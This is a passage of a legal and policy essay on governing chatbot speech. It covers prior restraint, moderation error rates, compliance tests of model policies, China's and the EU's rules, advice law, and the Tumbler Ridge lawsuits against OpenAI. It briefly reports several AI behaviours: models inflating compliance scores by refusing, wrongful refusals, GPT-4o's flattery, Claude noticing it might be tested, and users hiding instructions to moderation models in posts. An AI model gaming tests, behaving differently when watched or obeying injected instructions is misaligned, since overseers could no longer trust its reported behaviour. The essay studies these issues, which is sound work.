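American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning an official order that forbids speech before it happens. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court struck down a law under which a judge had closed a newspaper as a public nuisance. The usual reasoning is that a speaker who is punished afterwards has at least been heard, and a court can examine what was said. The classic example of prior restraint is a licensing system, such as the state board in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that had to approve films before cinemas showed them. The Court held that such a board must bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected and must take the dispute to court promptly.

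A law requiring official approval of a model's political answers before release would resemble Maryland's board, provided that courts treat the answers as someone's speech. But the regulator's decisions would be harder to review. A judge could watch a film the board had banned and decide whether a scene justified the ban. A regulator of training would have to use a sample of questions to judge how the model tends to answer, including answers it had not yet given. If the developer retrained the model to win approval, nobody could say which answers future voters had lost, and the retraining might also have affected subjects the regulator never mentioned.

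Laws that apply only after release differ in form from prior restraints. If a state fined developers whose models argued for abolishing income tax, an American court would probably treat the fine as punishment for an opinion, not as a prior restraint, and would almost certainly strike it down anyway. Yet the fine would work almost like a ban in advance, because the developer could comply only by changing the model or adding a filter before anyone asked. The developer can't decide whether to risk a fine for each answer, as a newspaper editor might for a single article.

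China controls generated content in advance and also imposes liability afterwards. Its 2023 rules require generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. Dai and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model refused about 31% of their pages on subjects sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. Many of the refusals were error messages, which suggests a filter produced them. However, Perplexity's retraining indicates that another DeepSeek model had also learned to avoid some subjects. A Chinese user who asks about these subjects can't appeal on behalf of a censored author, because no author wrote the missing answer.

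Some forms of state involvement in training are much less like censorship. A duty to publish a behaviour policy, or to keep records of how a model was trained, leaves the developer free to train whatever opinions it likes into the model. A rule against sexual images of real children targets material that courts generally treat as unprotected. But a regulator that could refuse a release for vague reasons could use even a safety test to bargain with the developer over politics.

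A licence to publish weights would also raise the question of prior restraint. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges held that requiring a licence before a mathematician could publish encryption source code online was a prior restraint. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding precedent. The panel relied on the fact that cryptographers read source code to understand one another's ideas. Researchers study weights too, but nobody can read a model's position on income tax in them, so a developer might do better to argue that a licence would keep people from using the model to write.

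## Error rates: governing moderation and models as systems

A regulator, a researcher or the model's developer can judge its behaviour by sampling its answers and estimating how often they go wrong. Large platforms have relied on such estimates for years because they handle too many posts to judge each one correctly.

### Choosing which mistakes to make

In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. Within a month its software was also blocking volunteers who sewed masks for hospitals, while missing some scammers' advertisements. In *Governing Online Speech*, the law professor Evelyn Douek (2021) treats such errors as a normal part of moderation. Any rule that a large platform enforces will produce false positives, where it acts against acceptable posts, and false negatives, where it leaves up posts that break the rule. Facebook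 acted on more than 105 million items in the last quarter of 2020, not counting spam and fake accounts. If 99% of those actions were correct, more than a million were wrong.

Douek argues that American free speech law already reflects a choice between these errors. Courts tolerate a great deal of harmful speech (false negatives) to avoid suppressing protected speech (false positives). Platforms used to take a similar approach, treating each post as a claim of right. They now weigh speech against interests such as safety and privacy, and enforce the result with software that is right only some of the time. At a given level of technical performance, a platform can usually miss fewer violations only by flagging more acceptable posts, so someone has to choose the balance between the two errors.

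The pandemic made that choice unusually visible. When moderators had to stay at home, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube relied more on software and announced that they would make more mistakes, mostly wrongful removals. They could instead have removed less and left up more false medical claims. According to Douek, platforms make milder versions of this choice all the time, and Facebook's former security chief has described policy teams testing different rules and comparing their false positive rates. Smaller platforms would not solve the problem, in Douek's view, because the total volume of speech would keep growing.

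### Why an accurate filter is usually wrong

Suppose one post in 10,000 breaks a rule, and a filter catches 99% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In a million posts there are 100 violations, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 acceptable posts. About 1% of its flags (99 of 10,098) are correct.

If p is the share of posts that break the rule, s the share of those the filter catches and f the share of acceptable posts it wrongly flags, then the proportion of flags that are right is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). When violations are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so most flags are wrong. If one post in ten broke the rule, about 92% of the same filter's flags would be right.

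The platform could raise the score at which the filter flags a post. The figures below compare the first filter with a hypothetical stricter setting, per million posts.

| | Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 99 | 80 |
| Violations missed | 1 | 20 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1% | 7% |

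The second setting spares about 9,000 acceptable posts and lets 19 more violations through. For threats of violence, a platform might prefer the first setting and pay people to check the flags. For misleading claims about a tax rise, the second looks better. If a user appealed the wrongful removal of one post, the reviewer would restore it without considering this choice, and the setting that produced thousands of similar mistakes would stay the same.

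### Appeals and the decisions that come before them

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that lawmakers tend to picture moderation as a court system, in which moderators act as judges and fairness means more rights of appeal. Douek thinks that correcting individual errors produces "accountability theatre", because the important decisions happen earlier, for example when a company chooses a threshold or decides how many reviewers to hire for each language. The article therefore calls for regulating how platforms organise and make those earlier decisions. A review on the legal site Jotwell summarises the advice as learning from administrative law, which governs how public agencies make rules and process large numbers of cases, rather than from courtroom procedure.

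Kate Klonick, whose earlier work Douek criticises, objected in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that scholars had described moderation as a system for two decades, so the "standard picture" that Douek attacks does not exist. Klonick's more practical objection is that choosing between individual appeals and systemic oversight puts hard-won protections for users at risk. Individual decisions are part of the system, and understanding the whole still requires looking at them. Klonick also worries about the government agency that would supervise the least visible parts of moderation.

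Both are partly right about appeals. Appeals give a platform lopsided information, because people whose posts are removed have more reason to complain than people who never saw a harmful post that should have been removed. Douek's argument is stronger for chatbots, because there is no removed post to restore. But complaints can reveal problems that tests miss. Users noticed the flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o after the model had done well in OpenAI's standard checks.

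### A written rule as a prompt

Choosing a rule's wording has become one of these earlier decisions. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify, describes an alternative to training a classifier on labelled posts. The platform puts its rule and a post into a language model's prompt and asks whether the post breaks the rule. It can then change the rule by editing the prompt, which removes much of the delay that Dave Willner described for older classifiers. OpenAI has published a model for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a written policy and returns a decision with an explanation.

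This convenience has a drawback, because small changes to a prompt's format can alter what a model produces. Palla and colleagues cite studies in which replacing paragraphs with bullet points, or changing capitalization, had this effect. The older method used thousands of labelled examples, which tended to even out individual misreadings of a rule, but a prompt does not do this. A platform can find out whether the model applies the rule as intended only by comparing its decisions with people's.

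Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, add that the model developer's instructions override a platform's prompt when the two conflict. Users can also try to hide instructions to the model in their posts. They conclude that these models should assist human decisions and not replace them, because a model cannot take responsibility for a removal and users need someone to appeal to. A small community that hands enforcement to a model may also lose the volunteers who understood its norms. A large platform can rewrite a rule in a minute, but it would be unwise to apply the new wording to a billion posts without first measuring its errors, which takes longer.

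### An answer is a sample

Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so one answer about income tax is a sample from all the answers the model might have given. A model therefore complies at some rate with a behaviour policy that forbids personal opinions on taxation, and a single good or bad answer is weak evidence of that rate.

A model can pass every test and still have a nonzero failure rate. If it fails each independent test with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with n passes, we can set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

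After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. That still allows up to a million failures in a billion conversations, though the real number may be far lower, or zero. To rule out more than 1,000 failures in a billion with the same confidence, the tester would need about three million clean tests. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%.

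Rare events in ordinary use can also involve many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was over a million people a week. OpenAI also reported that its updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% should not be applied to those million people, because OpenAI chose test conversations in which its models were likely to fail.

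The trade-off between blocking harmless requests and allowing harmful ones applies to models too. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters meant to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with dangerous weapons. In automated tests the filters cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but Claude refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or 3.8 million per billion. According to Anthropic, a later version reduced wrongful refusals to about 0.05%. Some wrongful refusals are easier to defend for weapons than for tax questions, because a needless refusal on taxes leaves someone without an answer, while a mistaken answer rarely kills anyone.

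### Do models follow their own policies?

*SpecEval* (2025) was an early attempt to measure this from outside the companies. It turned the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts, collected answers from 16 models and used language models to grade them. Anthropic's models did best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84% on Anthropic's constitution.

OpenAI has since published its own figures in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which tests models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the company's Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if the median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Part of the improvement may come from changes to the Spec, since OpenAI trained the older models before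 it wrote the current version. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they do not reflect how important each prompt is or how often people ask such things.

A 13% failure rate on this test does not mean that 13% of ChatGPT's answers break OpenAI's policy. The test counts clauses equally, even though some, such as obeying an instruction to reply only in haiku, come up much less often than others. The threshold is also strict, since a score of 5 out of 7 counts as a failure.

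A model's compliance score can depend considerably on the grader. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including the Model Spec, Claude's constitution and financial regulations. For each obligation they could test, they wrote a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking it. A Claude model graded the answers, and then models from two other companies graded them again. The tested models' ranking stayed the same, but one model's score moved by as much as 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale, depending on the grader. A law that required a compliance score of 0.8 would therefore need to specify the grader, since otherwise a company could raise its score more by choosing a lenient one than by improving its model.

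Refusals distort the scores too, so a compliance rate should be reported with a refusal rate. Rhodes and Singer leave out tests that a model declines to answer, and they note that a model can raise its score by refusing. Suppose a model follows the rule in 80 of 100 tests and breaks it in 20. If it refuses 15 of the tests it would have failed, it passes 80 of the remaining 85, and its score rises from 80% to 94%. If it also refuses 40 harmless tests it would have passed, it still scores 89% while answering fewer than half of the tests.

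Rhodes and Singer found that GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the testable hard constraints in the Model Spec, while two Claude models failed 0.0% and 9.1% of those in Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4o is an old model, and some documents are harder to obey than others. After adjusting for this difference in difficulty, they found no clear evidence that models follow their own developer's policy better than other models do. If that holds up, a good score may reflect good behaviour in general more than training on a particular document.

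Some errors come from the policy itself. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated situations in which a model could not satisfy two legitimate principles at once. When models gave widely different answers, the written policies usually contained a contradiction or an ambiguity. For example, a voter's request for a leaflet making the strongest possible case against a tax could set a principle of helping people on their own terms against a principle of presenting evidence in a balanced way. If the policy doesn't say which principle takes priority, a tester who marks the leaflet as a violation is making that decision. The paper also found wrongful refusals in every leading model it studied.

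These tests show what models do, but outsiders know less about what developers do to make models follow their policies. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, distinguishes behavioural evidence, such as test results and incident reports, from evidence about a developer's processes. It finds significant gaps in both and leaves open whether the law should require models to follow their specifications.

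### Risk assessment in Europe

The Digital Services Act is the main attempt to put systemic oversight into law. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the European Union must assess their "systemic risks" every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to affect those risks critically. The Act lists the spread of illegal content and harmful effects on fundamental rights, on elections and civic debate, and on public health, minors and wellbeing. Companies must take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce the risks they find. They must also pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

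The Act also makes companies publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms have to break these down by each official EU language, because a filter with a good average can still work badly in Maltese. Users keep the right to receive reasons, to complain internally and to go to a dispute body outside the company. The Act thus combines what Douek recommends with what Klonick wanted to preserve.

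It doesn't set an acceptable error rate. The company chooses most of its own measures and the auditor judges whether they are reasonable. This leaves room for complacent reports, but it also means that no official sets a target for how many posts of a given kind should be removed.

How the Act treats a chatbot depends on what it does and where it is offered. A chatbot inside a designated service falls within that service's risk assessment, as Google's AI summaries do in Google Search. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform. A separate chatbot does not obviously count as a platform, since it does not spread its users' posts to the public. But the Act's definition of a search engine covers services that search the web and return results "in any format". OpenAI reported that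 ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it.

Designation would make ChatGPT's effect on civic debate part of an annual assessment. It would probably not settle which parts of the service count as search, because an answer to a voter's question about a tax may draw on web pages, the model's training or both. The AI Act also requires evaluations of the most capable models, but the code of practice for these duties concentrates on severe risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An ordinary political lean in answers about taxation would hardly qualify.

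Auditors would also find few legal rules they could test by questioning a model, because most regulation covers what a company does, not what a sentence must contain. Rhodes and Singer judged that 68% of the obligations in AI developers' policies could be kept or broken in a single response, compared with about 25% of those in financial conduct regulation. An audit of a chatbot would therefore rely on the developer's own policy as its standard, and a developer with a vague policy would be hard to fail.

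### China's question banks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets the pass mark for safety assessments of chatbots. It took effect in November 2025 and replaced a technical document from 2024. It is formally a recommended standard, but regulators rely on such assessments when deciding whether to register a public chatbot.

A company must assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state or damage to the country's image. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of individual rights. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions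 it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a similar sample it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture.

Without the last requirement, a company could pass by training its chatbot to avoid politics altogether, much as a model can improve its compliance score by declining difficult tests. As test design, the full set of requirements is more complete than anything in the Digital Services Act, because it sets a limit on both kinds of error.

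It is also a clear case of a government choosing a model's values. Nobody in the assessment asks whether the approved answer on China's political system is true or fair. The same procedure would work for any list of approved answers, including one an American agency drew up to define neutrality, so good statistics are no evidence that the standard is legitimate.

A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still meet the thresholds, but at that rate a popular service would produce unacceptable answers constantly. Companies remain liable after launch, so they have reason to go far beyond the standard and add filters. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that companies were preparing 20,000 to 70,000 questions for the official review.

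### What a pass rate misses

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which developers rarely have. Test prompts are simpler than users' questions, as Guo and Wolfe acknowledge of their own, or harder, as with OpenAI's self-harm conversations. A platform can estimate prevalence from a random sample of the posts that people saw. A developer could do the same with conversations, but they are private, and outsiders can't repeat the estimate without access.

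Tests also have to be independent. If a tester rewrites 100 questions about taxation in 30 ways each, the 3,000 prompts may provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones, and passing 100 tests without a failure is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. Failures in use cluster in the same way, because a popular question that triggers a bad answer tends to do so for everyone who asks it.

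A model may behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test. Posts on a platform do not change when a moderator samples them, so this problem has no counterpart in the older literature on error rates.

Long conversations add another difficulty. If a model has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule in each reply, and replies are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 replies is about 9.5%. Real replies are not independent, because the model processes everything already in the conversation, including its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compared how often 15 models broke its requirements in an opening reply and in longer conversations,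 and found a rank correlation of 0.73. Models that do well at the start mostly do well later, but some change rank, so testing single replies is useful for screening models but cannot guarantee how they will behave in longer conversations. The correlation does not measure how much violation rates rise, and even these test conversations are short compared with the months that some people spend with a companion chatbot.

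A low overall failure rate can hide a group for whom the model works badly. If 5% of users write in a language in which the model fails 20% of the time, and it never fails for anyone else, the overall failure rate is only 1%.

The most serious gap in using error rates to govern a model's values is that every answer can pass while the answers together lean one way. Suppose a chatbot explains a proposed tax rise to 100 voters. Each explanation is accurate, mentions both sides and breaks no rule, so the violation rate is zero. But 65 of them open with the case against the tax. If the order were random, at least 65 would do so less than once in 500 trials, so the lean is almost certainly real. An auditor who graded the answers one by one would miss it, and so would a voter, who sees only one answer. Random mistakes push voters in different directions, but even a slight consistent slant pushes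 them all the same way. Finding it requires comparing many answers, for example with the paired prompts that researchers use to measure political bias, and somebody still has to decide how even the split should be.

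## Private advice and public speech

When a columnist argues for a higher income tax, an opponent can reply in the next day's paper. When an accountant tells a client to sell her house before the tax goes up, only the client hears it, and she may act on it that afternoon. The law mostly leaves critics to correct bad public argument, but it places duties on advisers because nobody else hears their advice and can correct it. An adviser owes a client care (the skill and attention of a competent practitioner), loyalty (putting the client's interests before the adviser's own) and confidentiality (not repeating what the client has said).

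Rules for broadcasters and platforms concern speech to the public, but people also ask chatbots the kind of question they would ask an accountant. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, classified a sample of conversations and put about 2% of messages under relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending roughly 18 billion messages a week, so that share is more than 300 million. A further 29% sought practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to questions.

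### Personal advice and general advice

The Supreme Court came close to a constitutional rule on advice in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The Securities and Exchange Commission had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an investment adviser after criminal convictions, and it wanted to stop him publishing investment newsletters. The Court ruled for Lowe on the wording of the statute, which the majority read as covering people who fit their advice to a client's portfolio and needs, but not publishers of newsletters that anyone could buy. The majority reasoned that personal dealings posed dangers of fraud and overreaching that publications on open sale did not.

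Justice Byron White thought the statute did cover newsletters, so he had to decide whether the First Amendment allowed that. In a concurrence that two other justices joined, he wrote that someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and claims to exercise judgment for that client based on the client's circumstances is practising a profession. The government may license such people, and any effect on their speech is incidental. Without this "personal nexus" between professional and client, a licensing rule restrains speech and must satisfy the First Amendment.

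A voter who asks a chatbot whether income tax should go up gets something like Lowe's newsletter, except that nobody else receives the same text. Suppose she instead says that she earns $85,000, that her husband is about to lose his job and that they owe $20,000, and asks whether to sell the house before the tax increase. Any useful answer takes her circumstances into account, as White's test requires. It is less clear whether the chatbot claims to exercise judgment on her behalf, since its maker's terms usually deny that it gives professional advice, while its tone often suggests that it does. The majority in *Lowe* also thought it significant that Lowe had no authority over his subscribers' money. An AI agent that could trade from the voter's brokerage account would be much closer to a regulated adviser than a chatbot that only answers questions.

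White also set limits that would help AI developers. He wrote that Congress could not declare editorial writers to be fiduciaries, with an adviser's duties of loyalty to their readers, and then stop "unqualified" writers from publishing. He added that refusing an applicant because of her beliefs could violate the First Amendment, even in a profession that the government may license.

### *NIFLA* and *Chiles*

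White's test never won a majority, but several appeals courts later treated "professional speech" as a category that states could regulate more freely. The Supreme Court rejected that category in 2018, when it ruled five to four for pregnancy clinics challenging a California law (SCOTUSblog, *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra*). The law required licensed clinics to post a notice that women could get free or low-cost contraception and abortions, and unlicensed clinics to post one saying they had no licence. A commentator on SCOTUSblog found the ruling hard to reconcile with *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which let Pennsylvania require doctors to give certain information to women seeking abortions.

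The decision, usually known as *NIFLA*, kept two exceptions. A state may require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services, and it may regulate conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech, such as by requiring surgeons to explain the risks before operating.

In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court considered how far the exception for conduct extends. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who only talks with her clients, challenged a state law against conversion therapy for minors, meaning attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. By eight votes to one, the Court held that the law, as applied to her talk therapy, regulates speech based on viewpoint, and it sent the case back because the lower courts had not applied sufficiently rigorous First Amendment scrutiny. Chiles had not disputed that Colorado could ban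 physical techniques.

Colorado compared its law with older rules for professionals, and Justice Neil Gorsuch rejected each comparison. Licensing laws traditionally test whether people are qualified and do not dictate their opinions. Informed-consent laws apply to physical procedures. In a malpractice suit, a patient has to prove that the professional's breach of duty caused an injury, which leaves room for honest disagreement. Colorado could take away a counsellor's licence simply for expressing a view. Gorsuch also noted that the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a disorder in 1952, and argued that Colorado's reasoning would have let a state forbid counsellors to affirm their gay clients at that time.

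Justice Elena Kagan joined the opinion but added that a law that was based on content but neutral between viewpoints would raise "a different and more difficult question". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. Stohr, in *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban*, quotes her remark that Chiles "is not speaking in the ether" but treating minors as a licensed professional. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision threatens the professions' authority to set enforceable standards. That worry is reasonable where a rule forbids certain advice in advance, but weaker for malpractice suits, which the Court used as an example of how to leave room for protected speech.

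If courts treat a chatbot's answers as speech, *Chiles* leaves states little room to specify which opinions an AI adviser may express, even if the service is called "therapy". A suit claiming that careless advice injured someone is more likely to succeed. Colorado also conceded that life coaches without a licence could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give, and a general-purpose chatbot has at least as good a claim to that treatment as they do.

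### Fiduciary duties for companies that know a lot about us

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed another way to regulate these relationships in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argues that doctors and lawyers have special duties because their patients and clients have to reveal private things, cannot easily judge the quality of the work and cannot watch what happens to the information. Users are in much the same position with a large online company that collects their data and invites their trust. Balkin concludes that such companies owe duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, though lighter ones than a doctor's. A social network could still sell advertising, but it could not use what it knows about people to manipulate them.

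Balkin also meant the proposal to solve a constitutional problem. A company might claim a First Amendment right to use or pass on data as it likes, but few people think a doctor has such a right over a patient's secrets. Since *NIFLA* and *Chiles*, this argument has been stronger for rules about what a company does with users' information than for rules about what it tells them. In 2018, fifteen senators introduced the Data Care Act, a bill along the lines Balkin proposed, but Congress did not pass it.

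Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many technology companies are, already owe duties to shareholders. When a company profits by keeping people scrolling, its directors cannot serve both shareholders and users. A doctor's income, by contrast, doesn't normally depend on selling a patient's attention. Khan and Pozen also feared that vague duties to users would make the companies look trustworthy and distract from efforts to limit their market power and business models.

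Balkin answered in 2020 that directors have never had a duty to shareholders to break the law, so a statute could require companies to put users first. This deals with the legal conflict but not the commercial one, because a company that profits from disloyalty will look for the narrowest reading of its duty. Companies that sell chatbot subscriptions have less reason to be disloyal than those that sell users' attention to advertisers. But in early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, promising that they would not influence the answers, while Anthropic announced that Claude would carry none. A woman asking ChatGPT about her debts currently has to rely on OpenAI's promise, which a duty of loyalty would let her or a regulator enforce.

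Several authors have adapted the idea to AI. In 2017, Balkin extended it to companies that operate algorithms and AI agents. *AI Loyalty* (2020), by Anthony Aguirre and colleagues, argues that designers should build systems to serve their users and disclose conflicts of interest. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, turns fiduciary duties into a procedure in which the designer studies the setting, identifies the people the system serves, works out their interests and then checks the system for loyalty and care.

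If a bank builds an assistant on another company's model, the bank pays for the assistant, but customers confide in it. A human adviser in that position would at least have to make clear that she works for the bank. Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows businesses to restrict what Claude does for users but not to turn it against them. Because the constitution is a company policy, users cannot enforce it the way they could enforce a fiduciary duty.

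White's example of the editorial writers shows where a fiduciary statute would probably fail in the United States. A legislature could plausibly require a chatbot to give loyal advice about the house and keep the debts secret, but it could not use the same duty to control what the chatbot tells everyone about whether income tax should rise.

### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the resulting lawsuits. OpenAI closed the account and did not contact the police. She opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

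Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026) reports on 30 more complaints, filed in San Francisco on September 2. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have alerted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They allege that the staff who reviewed the flagged conversations found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part and said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved in the decision. OpenAI maintains that the case did not meet its threshold for contacting police. After the shooting, it told Canadian officials that it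 had changed its criteria and would now refer such an account.

The plaintiffs rely partly on a duty that California courts created for therapists. In 1969 a student at the University of California killed Tatiana Tarasoff, two months after telling a university psychologist that he intended to. The campus police had briefly detained him, but nobody warned her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California's legislature later narrowed the duty to serious threats against people the therapist can reasonably identify.

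On November 18, 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the Northern District of California to dismiss all 41 suits, which by then included claims by British Columbia's government and the local school district. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, reports its argument that the standard for psychotherapists should not apply. The news site Infobae, drawing on the Canadian outlet The Logic and the court docket, sets out the rest of the motion. OpenAI argues that:

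- the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots;
- neither ChatGPT nor the company is a licensed psychotherapist under California law, so the duty to protect others does not apply;
- ChatGPT is a changing online service and not a product, which would defeat the product liability claims;
- none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and the user's daily messages had fallen from about 30 to about three from November 2025.

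The First Amendment defence is a natural response to the allegation that ChatGPT's answers helped or encouraged the attack. It has little to do with the allegation that OpenAI's staff read alarming messages and did not call the police, because that complaint would be the same if ChatGPT had never replied.

The court in *Tarasoff* based the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI holds no therapist's licence, but the plaintiffs can argue that a company takes on a similar role when it invites confidences, detects danger in them and has staff to assess it. OpenAI can reasonably reply that a therapist has met the patient and knows the history, while a reviewer has only text from an account whose owner may be writing a novel. It can add that if no message identified a target, even a therapist might have owed no duty under California's narrower rule, although the plaintiffs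 say that the reviewers saw a threat to real people.

The duty in *Tarasoff* is also an exception to confidentiality, so it applies to professionals who would otherwise have to keep quiet. The plaintiffs want to apply it to OpenAI, which never had a general duty of confidentiality and was largely free to contact the police. The suits concern whether it was required to do so.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces part of a complaint in another case, brought by an anonymous woman in California. She alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's system deactivated her former boyfriend's account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and that an employee reinstated it the next day although the chat logs named people he was stalking. She reported him in November. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but,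 she alleges, did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026. The claims are untested, but if they are true, a duty to warn would be easier to justify here than in Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI knew who was in danger and she had asked for help.

### Reading the conversations and keeping them secret

Moderation requires someone to read the content. On a platform, a moderator usually reads posts that other people can read too. The messages in the Tumbler Ridge logs had no other readers, and an adviser's promise of confidentiality would normally keep outsiders from reading them. So a company cannot promise both that nobody will see a conversation and that it will notice when the conversation becomes dangerous.

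Users' conversations with AI currently have little legal protection. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot force therapists to reveal what patients tell them in treatment, because patients won't speak frankly otherwise. Altman said in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT had no such privilege and that he thought they should. Two months earlier, in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, a judge had ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a fraud defendant could not withhold from prosecutors documents he had prepared with Claude, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's terms did not promise confidentiality.

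OpenAI said in August 2025 that its systems route conversations in which users appear to plan harm to others to a small team of reviewers, who may refer a case to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Federal law lets providers of online communications disclose messages to American authorities in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require them to.

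A legal duty to report would make the errors more serious, because a wrong flag could send police to someone's home. A filter that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would flag about 9,000 people. Reviewers would clear most of them, but a company liable only for failing to report would tend to refer the doubtful cases.

Some evidence suggests that duties to warn can backfire even for therapists. Griffin Edwards, in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), compared American states before and after they imposed mandatory duties and estimated that the laws raised homicides by about 5%. One explanation is that dangerous patients stop confiding, or that therapists avoid treating them. The states differed in other ways, so the estimate is not conclusive, but the mechanism would apply at least as strongly to chatbots. A user who expects a report to the police can quickly switch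 to a downloaded model on his own computer, where nobody else could read the conversation or warn anyone.

OpenAI has also asked the court to keep the full Tumbler Ridge logs sealed, arguing that disclosure could harm the police investigation. According to Infobae, the provincial government and the school district replied that sealing the logs would hide more than 4,000 pages, and proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. Judge Corley scheduled a hearing for December 17 on a request by Dow Jones, publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, to open the records, and on OpenAI's motion to have the case heard in British Columbia.

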